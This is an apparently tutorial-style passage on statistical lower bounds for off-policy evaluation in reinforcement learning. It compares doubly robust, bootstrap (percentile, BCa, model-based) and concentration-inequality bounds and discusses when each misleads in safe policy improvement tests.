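One such estimator is the plug-in estimator, which first uses the log to estimate how the environment behaves. Suppose the states and actions are few enough to count, and every trajectory has H steps. Starting from the last step, the program estimates the value of each action in each state as the average reward that followed it plus the estimated value of the next state. It then estimates each state's value by averaging its action values, weighted by π's probability of choosing each action. Repeating this back to the first step gives Ĵ.

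In their paper on the model-based bootstrap, Wang and colleagues state that this estimator is asymptotically normal with variance

V = Σ E_β[ (d_π(s, a) / d_β(s, a))² · Var(r + V_next(s′) | s, a) ], summed over the H steps.

Here d_π(s, a) is the probability that policy π is in state s and takes action a at that step, d_β is the same probability for the behaviour policy, and V_next(s′) is the value of the next state. The formula contains the ratio for one step at a time, not the product over all steps that makes importance weights so large.

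The result requires independent trajectories and coverage of every state and action that π can reach. The next state must also depend only on the current state and action (the Markov property), which allows the program to combine data from trajectories with different histories. If a visitor's response also depends on earlier advertisements, the state has to include them. This creates many more states with fewer observations of each, so the normal approximation may need much more data.

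Wang and colleagues note that, even when the data come from π itself, the plug-in estimator achieves the lowest possible asymptotic variance and a plain average of returns generally does not. The plain average includes random variation from the starting state and from π's choices, which the plug-in estimator removes by using the known probabilities.

A doubly robust estimator combines importance weights with a model's predictions. For a single decision, each term is

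X = m̂(π) + w · (G − m̂(a)),

where m̂(a) is the predicted return of the logged action and m̂(π) is the average prediction under π. If the behaviour probabilities are correct, X has expected value J however bad the model is. If the evaluation policy always takes one action, which the behaviour policy takes with probability e, the variance of X is

σ²/e + (m − m̂)²(1 − e)/e,

where m and σ² are the true mean and variance of that action's return, and m̂ is its predicted mean. In the example with 0 and 1 returns, the variance is 49.75 if the model predicts 0, which is the same as plain importance weighting, and 25 if it correctly predicts 0.5.

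A model that predicts too high a return can bring back the earlier failure. If it predicts 1, each term is 1 unless the action was taken and had a return of 0, in which case the term is −99. All 100 terms equal 1 in 61% of logs, which gives L = 1 although J = 0.5. Even a prediction of 0.51 gives an error rate of about 37%, because every term equals 0.51, which is above J, whenever the action is missing from the log. Rescaling the returns does not help, since G − m̂ can still be negative.

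For trajectories, even a perfect model leaves large weights in the doubly robust variance. Suppose that both advertisements in the twenty-step example have the same chance of a click, that clicks don't depend on earlier steps, and that each click has variance v. The variances per trajectory are then:

| Estimator | Variance |
|---|---|
| Average return from running π itself | 20v |
| Plug-in estimator on data from β | 33v |
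| Doubly robust estimator with a perfect model, on data from β | about 51,000v |

The doubly robust correction at each step still uses the product of all the ratios so far, which is why it doesn't need the Markov property to be unbiased.

The estimate is approximately normal only if its variance is finite and many decisions in the log carry substantial weight. The program also has to fit the model and correct it on different data. Otherwise the model can fit the noise in the log, which makes the remaining errors look smaller than they are. A standard solution is cross-fitting, which uses each half of the data to correct a model fitted on the other half.

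### Adding synthetic trajectories

*PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses cross-fitting to add trajectories from a generative model to a real log. It gives two kinds of interval, and only DR-PPI relies on normality.

DR-PPI estimates J, the average return over all starting states. It fits a generative model on one half of the log, uses it to simulate trajectories under the evaluation policy, and averages their returns. To correct the model's bias, it uses the real trajectories in the other half. For each one, it computes the importance-weighted return minus the average return of simulated trajectories with the same starting state. It adds the average of these differences to the simulated average. It then repeats the procedure with the halves swapped, averages the two estimates, and forms an interval by adding and subtracting a normal quantile times the estimated standard error.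 Its coverage guarantee holds only in the limit as the numbers of real and simulated trajectories grow.

The other method, CP-Gen, is for a single starting state and uses conformal prediction. It weights the differences between real and simulated returns to represent the evaluation policy, then takes their quantiles, so it doesn't assume a normal distribution. Because it approximates the weights from similar trajectories, its coverage can fall short of the chosen level. Its theorem is also about covering the return difference of one new pair of trajectories, not an expected return.

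Mandyam and colleagues tested both methods on inventory management, simulated sepsis treatment, a running robot and hospital records. In 25 or 50 repetitions per task, nominal 95% intervals from DR-PPI contained the true value 96 to 98% of the time, and those from CP-Gen 92 to 98%. Even with 50 repetitions, a method with true coverage of 90% would show coverage of 96% or more about 11% of the time.

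The reported coverage is also two-sided, so it doesn't show how often the lower end was too high. In the inventory task the average return is about −430, so large weights create a long lower tail unless the returns are rescaled. Mandyam and colleagues sometimes cap the weights at √n, and their theory does not account for the bias this causes. Capping lowers the expected estimate when returns are non-negative, which is safe for a lower bound, but raises it when returns are negative.

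The synthetic data helped most in the sepsis task, where the DR-PPI interval was 1.19 wide, compared with 1.58 for importance sampling with a normal interval. In the other three tasks, the two widths were almost the same. Mixing synthetic trajectories into the importance-sampling data gave much narrower intervals, but they missed the true value in all four tasks. More synthetic data reduces the standard error without removing the model's bias, so the interval narrows around the wrong value. Ordinary doubly robust intervals were far too wide in two tasks, where the learned value model was poor. On the hospital records, the interval was more than 10²¹ wide, while the true value was 0.746.

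### When earlier results decide what data to collect

So far the behaviour policy has been fixed in advance. Many systems instead change how they choose as results come in, so the observations are no longer independent. A bandit algorithm, for example, repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and gradually favours those that seem best.

*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple case with two equally good arms. Each arm is chosen with probability 0.5 in the first half of the experiment, and the arm with the higher average so far is chosen with probability 0.9 in the second half. If arm 1's early rewards happen to be low, it gets little further data, so its average tends to stay low. If they happen to be high, it gets more data, which brings its average back down. Its final sample mean is therefore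 too low on average.

Importance weighting removes this bias, but the estimate is not normally distributed even after a million decisions. Arm 1's weights in the second half are about 1.1 if it does well in the first half and 10 if it does badly. The standard error is about twice as large when it does badly, so the estimate follows a mixture of a narrow and a wide distribution.

For a lower bound on arm 1 in this experiment, the error rate stays close to the nominal 5%. It is about 4.4% with the sample mean and 5.9% with the importance-weighted mean, which is less safe even though it is unbiased. Hadad and colleagues call the example "relatively benign" because the algorithm adapts only once.

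Their remedy is to give each doubly robust term an extra weight h, so that the total variance no longer depends on how the experiment went. If e is the probability of choosing the arm at a given time, that step contributes roughly h²/e to the variance, so setting h = √e makes all the contributions equal. The resulting studentised estimate is asymptotically normal if the choice probabilities are known and positive, the effective sample size keeps growing, and no small group of terms dominates. Either the reward model must also become accurate or the choice probabilities must converge. The method doesn't help if the algorithm stops trying an arm after a limited number of attempts.

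*Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (2021) extends asymptotic normality to algorithms whose choices also depend on context, such as information about a visitor. Its estimator needs a good estimate of each term's variance, made using only earlier data. In experiments on 57 data sets, its confidence intervals had correct coverage where previous methods failed.

Some algorithms need no such remedy in the long run. *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments* (2024) describes settings in which the effect of adaptivity "washes away" and the usual normal intervals remain valid. This can still take a long time, as Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, show for a widely used algorithm called UCB1. At each time t, it chooses the arm with the highest value of

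sample mean + √(2 ln t / number of times chosen).

Sample means under this algorithm are asymptotically normal but biased downwards. If two arms tie for best and their rewards have standard deviation 1, the leading term of the bias is about 0.095 standard errors after a million decisions and still about 0.067 after a trillion. This bias makes a lower bound slightly conservative and an upper bound slightly unsafe. If there is a single best arm, its mean is much less biased. Under other common algorithms, including Thompson sampling and ε-greedy, the number of times an arm is chosen may not become predictable, and normality can then fail even in the limit.

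*Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) reports that standard intervals often have coverage well below the nominal level when the policy being evaluated is itself adaptive. Its method fits a simulator to the data, runs the adaptive policy in it, and allows for the simulator's error when constructing the interval. This avoids importance weights and assumptions about the algorithm's stability, but the guarantee is again only asymptotic.

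The betting bound described earlier remains exact with adaptive data. It requires only that each value has expected value J given everything that came before, and that each stake depends only on earlier data. Importance-weighted returns satisfy the first condition if the choice probabilities are known and positive. UCB1 chooses arms without randomness, so importance weighting is impossible, but an engineer can still bet on one arm's unweighted rewards each time the algorithm chooses that arm.

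## How does the bootstrap build a bound, and when does it mislead?

The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, uses simulation to approximate the distribution of the estimate of J, whereas the normal approximation takes the distribution's shape from theory. The bootstrap treats the log as if it were the whole population of trajectories, draws many new logs from it, and measures how much the estimate varies across them.

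### The percentile bootstrap

The simplest version works for any estimator of J:

1. Draw n trajectories from the log at random, with replacement. Some appear several times in this resample and others not at all.
2. Compute the estimate of J from the resample, exactly as from the original log.
3. Repeat both steps B times.
4. Sort the B estimates. L is the value with a fraction δ of them below it.

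Carpenter and Bithell (2000), in their guide for medical statisticians, *Bootstrap confidence intervals*, report that most practitioners suggest a B of 1,000 to 2,000. Carpenter and Bithell take the value at position δ(B + 1) in the sorted list, which is the 100th smallest estimate when B = 1,999 and δ = 0.05. If the position is not a whole number, they interpolate between the two neighbouring values.

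In the running example, the resample means have a standard deviation of about 0.0199, and the 100th smallest of the 1,999 means is about 0.567. The t bound is also 0.567, so the candidate passes with either bound.

Carpenter and Bithell distinguish two sources of error. Monte Carlo error comes from using a limited number of resamples, so drawing more reduces it. Here it moves L by about 0.001 between runs of the program. Bootstrap error comes from using the log in place of the true distribution, and only collecting more trajectories reduces it.

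The percentile method's logic is also questionable. A lower bound is wrong when the estimate is too high by more than the method allows for, so the upper tail of the estimation errors should matter. But the percentile method reads L from the lower tail of the resampled estimates. The statistician Peter Hall likened this to "looking up the wrong statistical tables backwards". The "basic" bootstrap uses the upper tail instead. It measures how far the 1 − δ quantile of the resampled estimates lies above the original estimate, and subtracts that distance from the original estimate.

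For the mean of skewed returns, however, the basic version does worse. Suppose a policy occasionally fails badly. The resampled means then have a short upper tail, so the basic bound subtracts less than the t bound, although a long lower tail calls for subtracting more. The expansion that gave the t bound's error rate in the previous section also covers the bootstrap bounds. With γ again the skewness of the returns and δ = 0.05:

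| Bound | Approximate error rate |
|---|---|
| Basic bootstrap | 0.05 − 0.14 γ/√n |
| Student's t | 0.05 − 0.11 γ/√n |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.05 − 0.08 γ/√n |
| BCa bootstrap | 0.05, with no term in 1/√n |

The percentile bound therefore removes only about a quarter of the t bound's skewness error. In small samples, it is also too close to the sample mean (*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, 2014). With 10 normally distributed returns, it subtracts about 1.56 standard errors from the mean, compared with 1.83 for the t bound, and its error rate is nearly 8%.

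### Bias correction and acceleration

The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap takes L from a different position in the same sorted list, one determined by two numbers computed from the data. Thomas and colleagues use BCa with 2,000 resamples.

The first is the bias term

z₀ = Φ⁻¹(share of resampled estimates below the original estimate),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If half the resampled estimates are below the original, z₀ is zero. If only 40% are, z₀ is −0.25, and BCa lowers the bound.

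The second number, a, is called the acceleration because it describes how quickly the standard error changes as the true value changes. BCa estimates it with the jackknife, which leaves out one trajectory at a time. If yᵢ is the estimate without trajectory i and ȳ is the average of the yᵢ, then

a = Σ (ȳ − yᵢ)³ / (6 [Σ (ȳ − yᵢ)²]^(3/2)).

For a sample mean, this is the skewness of the sample divided by 6√n.

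With z = Φ⁻¹(1 − δ), which is 1.645 at the 95% level, the adjusted normal quantile is

z_L = z₀ − (z − z₀) / (1 + a(z − z₀)).

L is the value at position (B + 1)Φ(z_L) in the sorted list, again with interpolation if necessary. Efron and Narasimhan (2021), in *Easy-to-Use Programs for Bootstrap CIs*, give an equivalent formula. If z₀ and a are both zero, Φ(z_L) equals δ and BCa reduces to the percentile method.

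In the running example with beta-shaped returns, the skewness is −0.29, so z₀ and a are both about −0.005. BCa uses the 4.8% quantile instead of the 5%, and L is still about 0.567. The correction is larger with 20 returns and stronger skewness. BCa then uses roughly the 7.8% quantile when the skewness is 1.4 and the 2.8% quantile when it is −1.4. The correction therefore raises the bound when the long tail is above the mean and lowers it when the tail is below.

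This can make BCa less conservative than the t bound on importance-weighted returns, which usually have a long upper tail, but it also removes the t bound's safety margin. Thomas drew samples of 5 to 2,000 values from a gamma distribution with a long upper tail. The t bound's error rate started below 5% and rose towards it as the samples grew, while BCa's was slightly above 5% at most sample sizes.

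### What second-order accuracy promises

BCa is "second-order accurate", meaning that the gap between its actual and nominal coverage shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For one-sided t and percentile bootstrap bounds, the gap generally shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. DiCiccio and Efron (1996), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, describe the aim as improving on the accuracy of standard intervals by an order of magnitude.

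But a rate of convergence doesn't limit the error at any particular sample size. A gap of C/n could be 0.1 or 10 percentage points with 100 trajectories, because C depends on the unknown distribution of returns. Even for the 10 normal returns above, where there is no skewness to correct, BCa puts the bound too close to the sample mean, as the percentile method does. In second-order theory, this error is a negligible term of size 1/n.

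The double bootstrap can reduce this error. It bootstraps each resample, measures how often the resulting bounds are wrong, and adjusts the nominal level accordingly. *Quantifying Uncertainty* (2024) found it to be the best method overall in simulations covering many distributions and statistics, though not for the smallest samples.

Resampling cannot produce an event that the log lacks. The policy from an earlier section returns 0.6 in 99% of runs and 0 in the rest, so J = 0.594. In 37% of samples of 100 runs, every return is 0.6. Every resample then has a mean of 0.6, so the percentile bound is also 0.6, which is above J. The BCa bound is undefined because z₀ is minus infinity and a is zero divided by zero. A program needs a special rule for this case, and a rule that returns the sample mean will make the same mistake as the percentile bound.

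If the log contains just one failure, by contrast, that failure appears in about 63% of the resamples, sometimes more than once. The 5% quantile comes from resamples with three copies of the failure, so the percentile bound is about 0.582, which is valid. A bound that is wrong 37% of the time can therefore look reasonable in most of the logs an engineer sees.

The bootstrap is misleading in the same way on the all-zeros logs from the previous section, and the remedy is again to rescale the returns before weighting them. In preliminary tests, Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017, *Bootstrapping with Models*) found that bootstrapping importance-weighted returns without rescaling gave overconfident bounds.

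Thomas and colleagues defend BCa partly by pointing out that medical researchers commonly use it. That is some evidence that BCa works on ordinary clinical measurements, but those rarely include a product of twenty probability ratios. It is little evidence that BCa works on logs in which a few trajectories have most of the weight.

### Bounding weighted estimates

The bootstrap's main advantage is that it can bound almost any statistic. The concentration inequalities described earlier mostly need n separate values with expected value J, and the t bound needs a formula for the standard error. The bootstrap only needs a program that computes an estimate from a log.

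In the advertising log, where 550 visitors saw A and 450 saw B, the weighted importance sampling estimate was 0.093. To bootstrap it, the program draws 1,000 visitors with replacement, keeping each visitor's weight and click together, and divides the sum of the weighted clicks by the sum of the weights. Over many resamples, the 5% quantile of these estimates is about 0.074, which is below the true value of 0.092.

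Thomas recommends BCa with a related estimator that divides by the sum of the weights separately at each step. Thomas's pseudocode for weighted estimates still computes the jackknife term from plain averages, whereas Efron and Narasimhan define it by recomputing the statistic with each trajectory left out in turn.

The bootstrap can mislead because the estimator is biased towards J(β), the behaviour policy's expected return, and this bias fades only as the log grows. The bootstrap measures how much the estimates vary around their centre, but in a small log that centre may be close to J(β). If π is worse than β, the whole distribution is then too high, and so is L.

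Thomas observed this on the grid-world problem. The behaviour policy had an expected return of about 0.97, and the evaluation policy was worse. With few trajectories, the average BCa bound on the evaluation policy was above that policy's true expected return. This happened with no other combination of policies in those experiments, and the problem went away with more data.

When π is better than β, the same bias is harmless for a lower bound. In the advertising simulation, Thomas's weighted estimate of the new policy's click rate was 0.484%, below the true 0.496%, because the bias pulled it toward the old policy's rate, which was even lower.

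### Do these errors lead to false claims of improvement?

Thomas calls the behaviour "concerning" but "not damning". If π is worse than β, a bound that is too high for π still tends to be a lower bound on J(β), so a safety test with J(β) as its baseline should still reject π. Hanna and colleagues make the same argument and call the bias harmless for policy improvement.

To check this, Thomas counted "severe" errors, in which L was above both J(π) and J(β). On the two pairs of grid-world policies where π was worse, BCa's ordinary error rate was much too high with few trajectories, but its severe error rate remained reasonable. Each rate came from only 100 trials, which is enough to rule out a very high severe error rate but not one moderately above 5%. If the true rate were 8%, about 18% of such sets of 100 trials would still contain five severe errors or fewer.

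Both rates can be calculated in a small example where each trajectory is one decision between a good action, which succeeds 90% of the time, and a bad action, which succeeds 10% of the time. Success gives a return of 1 and failure gives 0. The behaviour policy takes the good action with probability 0.99 and the evaluation policy with probability 0.5, so J(β) = 0.892 and J(π) = 0.5. The importance weights are about 0.505 for the good action and 50 for the bad one. By the rough measure used earlier, 100 logged decisions are equivalent to about four from π.

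In 37% of logs with 100 decisions, the bad action never appears. All the weights are then equal, and the weighted estimate is just the success rate of the good action, about 0.9. The percentile bootstrap applied to the weighted estimate reaches various levels this often:

| Level | Share of logs in which L reaches it |
|---|---|
| J(π) = 0.5 | about 40% |
| A lenient baseline of 0.85 | about 24% |
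| J(β) = 0.892 | about 5% |

The last row supports Thomas. The bound exceeds the true return eight times as often as it should, but it leads to the false conclusion that the policy improves on β in only about one log in twenty.

The middle row shows why the baseline matters. An engineer might accept a return slightly below the current policy's in exchange for lower costs, and so set J₀ to 0.85. The safety test would then, in nearly a quarter of logs, accept a policy whose true return is 0.5. The test can make a similar error if the log combines data from several policies. The weighted estimate may then be close to the return of an old policy that was better than the current one, while the baseline is the current policy's return. Thomas therefore recommends weighted estimates only if a lower bound on the best behaviour policy's return would be acceptable.

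Thomas's argument also assumes that the bootstrap works for β itself. Suppose the good action always succeeds and the bad one always fails, so that J(β) = 0.99 and J(π) is still 0.5. If the bad action is missing from the log, every return is 1, so every resample gives an estimate of 1. L is then 1, and the safety test accepts π as an improvement over β. This happens in 37% of logs. With ordinary importance weighting, the same logs give L ≈ 0.505, which is only 0.005 too high, and the test rejects π. Deployed policies often have few failures, so this exception could matter in practice.

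The sum of the weights gives some warning. Its expected value is 100, but it is only about 50.5 when the bad action is missing from the log. A sum that low indicates that the log contains too little, or none, of something π does.

### Bootstrapping a learned model

Hanna and colleagues apply the percentile bootstrap to two estimators that use a model of the environment. In the model-based bootstrap, they fit a new model to each resample of trajectories, simulate π in it, and average the simulated returns. These estimates vary much less than importance-weighted ones because they don't require multiplying many weights together.

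They identify two sources of bias. The log may contain no examples of some action in some state, so the program has to assume what would happen. The chosen type of model may also be unable to represent the real environment, for example if it assumes straight-line relationships where the real ones are curved. More data reduce the first problem if β sometimes takes the missing actions, but they don't fix the second.

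The bootstrap does not detect the second kind of bias. Every resample produces a model that is wrong in the same way, so the estimates cluster around a wrong value. As the log grows, their spread shrinks and L approaches that value. If the value is below J(π), the bound is safe but never becomes tight. If it is above, the error rate rises towards 100% with more data.

The second estimator, weighted doubly robust, starts from a weighted importance-sampling estimate and uses the model's predictions to cancel some of its random variation. With enough data, it approaches J(π) even if the model is wrong. In small logs, it has the same bias towards J(β) as the weighted estimate. To save computing time, Hanna and colleagues fit one model to the whole log and use it for every resample, so the resampled estimates leave out the variation that refitting the model would cause.

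They tested both methods on 95% lower bounds. In mountain car, the behaviour policy chose actions at random and the evaluation policy reached the goal in about 35 steps. If the log lacked an action in some state, the model kept the car where it was, which made the estimates pessimistic. Both methods' bounds came close to the true value with less data than bootstrapped importance sampling needed, and in 400 trials per log size their error rates were mostly well below 5%. With only two trajectories, every method's error rate could exceed 5%.

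The other task was a continuous "cliff world", in which a point moves past cliffs to a goal. Hanna and colleagues used either a linear model, which matched the real dynamics, or a polynomial one that could not represent them. With the wrong model, the model-based bound quickly settled at a value that was too low. An error in that direction is safe, but the method doesn't guarantee that direction. The wrong model also made the doubly robust bound looser than the bound from plain weighted importance sampling until the log became larger.

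Hanna and colleagues excluded bounds above the true value when they plotted each method's average bound, so that a method would not look tighter because of its errors. The averages therefore have to be read together with the error rates.

They also proved an upper limit on the model's bias. It is proportional to the length of the trajectories, the largest possible reward, and the square root of a measure of how much the model's trajectory probabilities differ from the real ones. Subtracting this limit from L would protect against bias, but the limit is too large to leave a useful bound. They advise testing the model's predictions on trajectories held back from fitting, weighting the error on each trajectory by how likely π is to encounter it, and using another method if the model predicts poorly.

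Sometimes a model is the only option. Hospital records, for example, may show which treatments doctors chose but not the probability of each choice, so an engineer cannot calculate the importance weights directly.

### Whole trajectories or single transitions

All the methods so far resample whole trajectories. If the data are only used to fit a model, one could instead resample single transitions (a state, an action, a reward and the next state). A log of 100 trajectories with 20 steps each contains 2,000 transitions, so the sample looks much larger.

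The bootstrap can mislead when it resamples single transitions, because transitions from one trajectory may depend on each other. Suppose an engineer averages clicks over visitors who see twenty advertisements each, and a visitor's clicks at any two steps have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of a visitor's total is then 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times what it would be with independent clicks. Resampling single steps destroys the correlation, so the bootstrap underestimates the standard error by a factor of √2.9 ≈ 1.7, and a nominal 95% lower bound would be above the true mean about 17% of the time. Resampling whole visitors keeps the correlation. For hierarchical data, the R package *ClusterBootstrap* similarly resamples whole clusters of related observations.

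Kostrikov and Nachum nevertheless resample transitions in *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2020). They prove that the resulting intervals for a plug-in estimate become correct as the sample grows, but they assume that transitions are drawn independently, that rewards are bounded, and that every action π takes in any state appears in the data with a probability above some fixed positive minimum. This last condition, a strict form of coverage, almost never holds with continuous states or actions.

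They require this coverage condition because a tiny change in the data can otherwise make the estimate jump. If the log contains no examples of an action, the program uses a default guess for its result, but a single example replaces that guess entirely. The usual proof that the bootstrap works doesn't apply to an estimate that jumps like this. Kostrikov and Nachum smooth the jump by mixing the default guess into every estimate. They weight the guess as if it were a number of extra observations proportional to the log's size, so its influence doesn't fade as the log grows. The bootstrap is then valid without the coverage condition, but for the smoothed estimate's target rather than J(π).

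The intervals are still too narrow in small samples. With a single transition, every resample is identical and the interval is a single point. On Frozen Lake, a grid problem with random movement, Kostrikov and Nachum generated 200 logs of each size and found that coverage was far below the nominal level for logs of fewer than 50 episodes. They improved coverage by adding two copies of every transition, one with a slightly higher reward and one with a slightly lower one. When they changed the reward by a quarter of the rewards' standard deviation, coverage in small samples was close to the nominal level and usually slightly above it. The user has to judge how large the change should be, and too large a change makes the intervals too wide to be useful.

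According to Wang and colleagues, Botao Hao and colleagues later showed in experiments that resampling transitions can misrepresent the distribution of errors. Hao and colleagues also proved that resampling whole trajectories is valid in the limit for a class of problems with linear structure. The choice between transitions and trajectories matters less for a plug-in estimator if the next state depends only on the current state and action, because the estimator's errors at successive steps are then uncorrelated in large samples, unlike the clicks in the example above.

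### Coverage in small and large logs

Wang and colleagues compared the two resampling units with their own model-based bootstrap, which fits one model to the original log, simulates many new logs of the same size under the behaviour policy, and computes the plug-in estimate for π from each. The simulated logs replace resampled ones, whereas Hanna and colleagues simulate π in each model to obtain the estimate itself. Wang and colleagues' method can also use incomplete trajectories and isolated transitions. Its guarantee is asymptotic and again requires coverage.

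In their cliff-walking problem, a program moves across a grid with random slips. Each step costs 1 and a fall costs 50. The evaluation policy is nearly optimal, and the log comes from a version of it that sometimes acts at random. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals, with their average width in brackets:

| Trajectories | Model-based | Whole trajectories | Single transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
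| 50 | 72% (687) | 93% (944) | 99% (2,370) |
| 100 | 86% (96) | 99% (67) | 100% (264) |
| 200 | 88% (5.6) | 94% (5.6) | 90% (5.5) |
| 500 | 95% (3.5) | 93% (3.5) | 95% (3.5) |
| 1,000 | 94% (2.5) | 94% (2.5) | 95% (2.5) |

With 50 trajectories, the higher coverage of the two resampling methods is of little use, because an interval 944 wide is almost uninformative about a return that can be estimated to within a few points from a larger log. The model-based interval is worse because it is also extremely wide on average, yet misses the true value more than a quarter of the time. A few enormous intervals probably raise the average, while many of the others are too narrow. With 500 trajectories, the three methods perform almost equally.

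The model-based method did better in a second problem with two states, where the behaviour policy chose both actions equally often. With 100 trajectories, all three methods had coverage of 92 or 93%, but the model-based method gave the narrowest intervals, with an average width of 1.36, compared with 1.53 for resampling whole trajectories and 1.77 for resampling single transitions. Simulating new logs therefore seems to help when the original log covers every action well, and to be risky when it doesn't.

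Each coverage figure comes from 100 simulated logs. If a method's true coverage were 95%, its measured coverage would typically vary by about two percentage points, so 72% is clearly too low, but a difference such as 93% against 95% is too small to distinguish from chance. Wang and colleagues also used only 100 resamples per interval, far fewer than the usual 1,000 to 2,000, so each end of a 95% interval depends on the two or three most extreme values.

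The intervals are two-sided basic intervals, which take their lower end from the upper tail of the simulated errors. The published figures don't show how often the intervals miss on each side. When rare falls give the returns a long lower tail, the expansion for sample means suggests that the lower end would be too high more often than the overall coverage implies. An engineer who wanted a 95% lower bound for cliff-walking would have to measure separately how often the lower end exceeds the true return.

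## Which method is tightest on the same data, and how often is each wrong?

The last two columns of this table give each method's 95% lower bound in the running example, where the sample mean is 0.60, the standard deviation is 0.20 and the baseline is 0.55. For methods that use more than the mean and standard deviation, the returns have the same beta shape as before.

| Method | Guarantee | Assumption besides independence | Effect of the largest possible return b | Must returns share one distribution? | L, n = 100 | L, n = 1,000 |
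|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Exact | Known limits | Margin grows with b/√n | No | 0.478 | 0.561 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Exact | Same known limits for all returns | One term grows with b/n | No | 0.459 | 0.574 |
| Truncation | Exact | No negative returns | None | No | 0.430 | 0.570 |
| Anderson | Exact | Known lower limit | None | Yes | 0.490 | 0.563 |
| Betting | Exact | No negative returns | None | No | 0.549 | 0.584 |
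| Gaffke | Exact | No negative returns | None | No | 0.560 | 0.589 |
| Student's t | Approximate | Sample mean close to normal | None | No | 0.567 | 0.590 |
| BCa bootstrap | Approximate | Log resembles the true distribution | None | No | 0.567 | 0.590 |

With 100 trajectories, the safety test accepts the candidate if it uses Student's t, BCa or Gaffke's bound. The betting bound falls 0.001 below the baseline, and the four older exact bounds fall at least 0.06 below it. With 1,000 trajectories, the test accepts the candidate with all eight methods. The BCa and t bounds agree here because the returns are nearly symmetric.

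Truncation does worse than empirical Bernstein in this example because its threshold is never below 1. It leaves every return unchanged and wastes the fifth of the data used to choose the threshold. Truncation helps only when importance weights are large.

Thomas also tested a bound that splits the returns into groups and takes the median of the group means. This limits the influence of a few extreme values, but the formula has very large constants. In the running example, L would be about −0.68 with 100 trajectories and 0.36 with 1,000, and the candidate would need about 14,500 trajectories to pass.

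The "No" for Student's t in the fifth column relies on Lyapunov's version of the central limit theorem, which allows each value to have its own distribution but requires that no single value contribute a noticeable share of the total variance. A log from several behaviour policies can violate this requirement if a few trajectories come from a policy with much larger importance weights than the rest.

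### Error rates on a skewed distribution

In 2015, Thomas and colleagues drew samples of 20 to 2,000 values from a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 50, which has a mean of 100 and a long upper tail. They ran 100,000 trials and counted an error each time a 95% lower bound exceeded 100. The truncation bound produced no errors. The t bound's error rate was below 5% in small samples and approached 5% in large ones, while BCa's stayed near 5% throughout.

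In the dissertation, Thomas repeated the simulation with a million trials and samples as small as five. Neither truncation nor Anderson's bound produced any errors. BCa's error rate was slightly above 5%, as noted earlier, and with so many trials the excess is too consistent to be chance.

The results for t match the skewness formula given earlier. The gamma distribution has a skewness of about 1.4, so the formula predicts error rates of about 1.5% with 20 values, 3.9% with 200 and 4.7% with 2,000.

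The exact truncation bound was never wrong, but it is looser than the t bound, especially with few values. By a rough calculation, the t bound averages about 73 with 20 values and 97 with 2,000, while the truncation bound averages about 9 and 93, even with the best threshold. With 20 values, the truncation bound is therefore of little use to anyone who needs to know whether the mean is above, say, 50.

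The simulation is weak evidence that BCa's error rate stays near 5% on long trajectories, because importance weights can be far more skewed than the simulation's gamma distribution. Thomas and colleagues describe that distribution's upper tail as similar to that of importance-weighted returns, but its skewness is 1.4, while the importance weights in the example with twenty advertisements have a skewness of about 730. By the 121γ² rule, the t bound needs about 240 gamma values to bring its error rate within one percentage point of 5%, and would need about 64 million trajectories with those weights.

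### Gridworld, mountain car and advertising

The dissertation also compares the methods on importance-weighted data from the four-by-four grid, mountain car and the advertising simulator. Thomas averaged each bound over 100 trials and used the same estimator for most of the bounds, the non-negative form of per-decision importance sampling.

BCa combined with a weighted estimator gave the tightest bounds in all three problems, and truncation gave the tightest exact bounds. The dissertation's text treats the BCa combination as approximate, though one table lists it as exact. On the grid, BCa was tighter than the t bound in every comparison that used the same estimator. The clipping bound of Bottou and colleagues was the loosest of the approximate methods. The median-of-means, Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds never rose above zero.

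The winning combination benefits from both the bootstrap and a less variable estimator, so its lead over t isn't due to the bootstrap alone. Comparing BCa and t with the same estimator is fairer. BCa's advantage there probably comes from its skewness correction, since a long upper tail makes t conservative.

On the grid, the error rates were close to zero for all the exact bounds and roughly 5% for the t and BCa bounds. The weighted BCa bound also erred about 5% of the time when the evaluation policy was at least as good as the behaviour policy. When the evaluation policy was worse, the weighted BCa bound erred far too often on small logs because the weighted estimator is biased.

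With only 100 trials behind each rate, even zero errors is compatible with a true error rate of up to 3%.

For mountain car, Thomas held each chosen action for 20 time steps to keep trajectories short. With longer trajectories, the bounds that depend on the range could produce numbers too large for the computer to represent.

### How much data a learner needs to improve

Thomas and colleagues also tested how the choice of bound affects a learner that searches for a better policy. In mountain car, the learner used one fifth of the trajectories to find a candidate and the rest for the safety test, with δ = 0.05. The baseline was an estimate of the initial policy's return. They ran 100 trials with each of four log sizes.

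The truncation bound never led to a change of policy with 50 trajectories, but it did with 900. Student's t needed less data than truncation, and BCa needed the least. With 200 trajectories, learners using t or BCa ended with an average return of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 5,000, all three methods reached an optimal policy.

Thomas and colleagues reduced the data that truncation needed from 900 trajectories to 400 by using cross-validation to decide how far the search could move the candidate policy from the initial one. Without this restriction, the search tended to find candidates that looked excellent on the small training set but failed the safety test.

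In a second version, the learner collected data in batches, always using the best policy it had accepted so far. With BCa, it could improve the policy after as few as 50 trajectories. After 200 trajectories, the t and BCa learners had average returns between 0.7 and 0.86, compared with 0.6 when all the data came from the initial policy. Better policies produce data more relevant to the next candidate, which tightens its bounds.

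These experiments compare whole learning algorithms, not just bounds. While searching, each learner predicts whether a candidate will pass that learner's safety test, so learners with different bounds may propose different candidates. In the batch-by-batch version, they also then collect different data.

Thomas and colleagues counted how often the batch-by-batch learners accepted a policy worse than the baseline. This never happened on the grid or in advertising, though the advertising result comes from only ten runs per method. In mountain car it happened less than 0.6% of the time with every bound.

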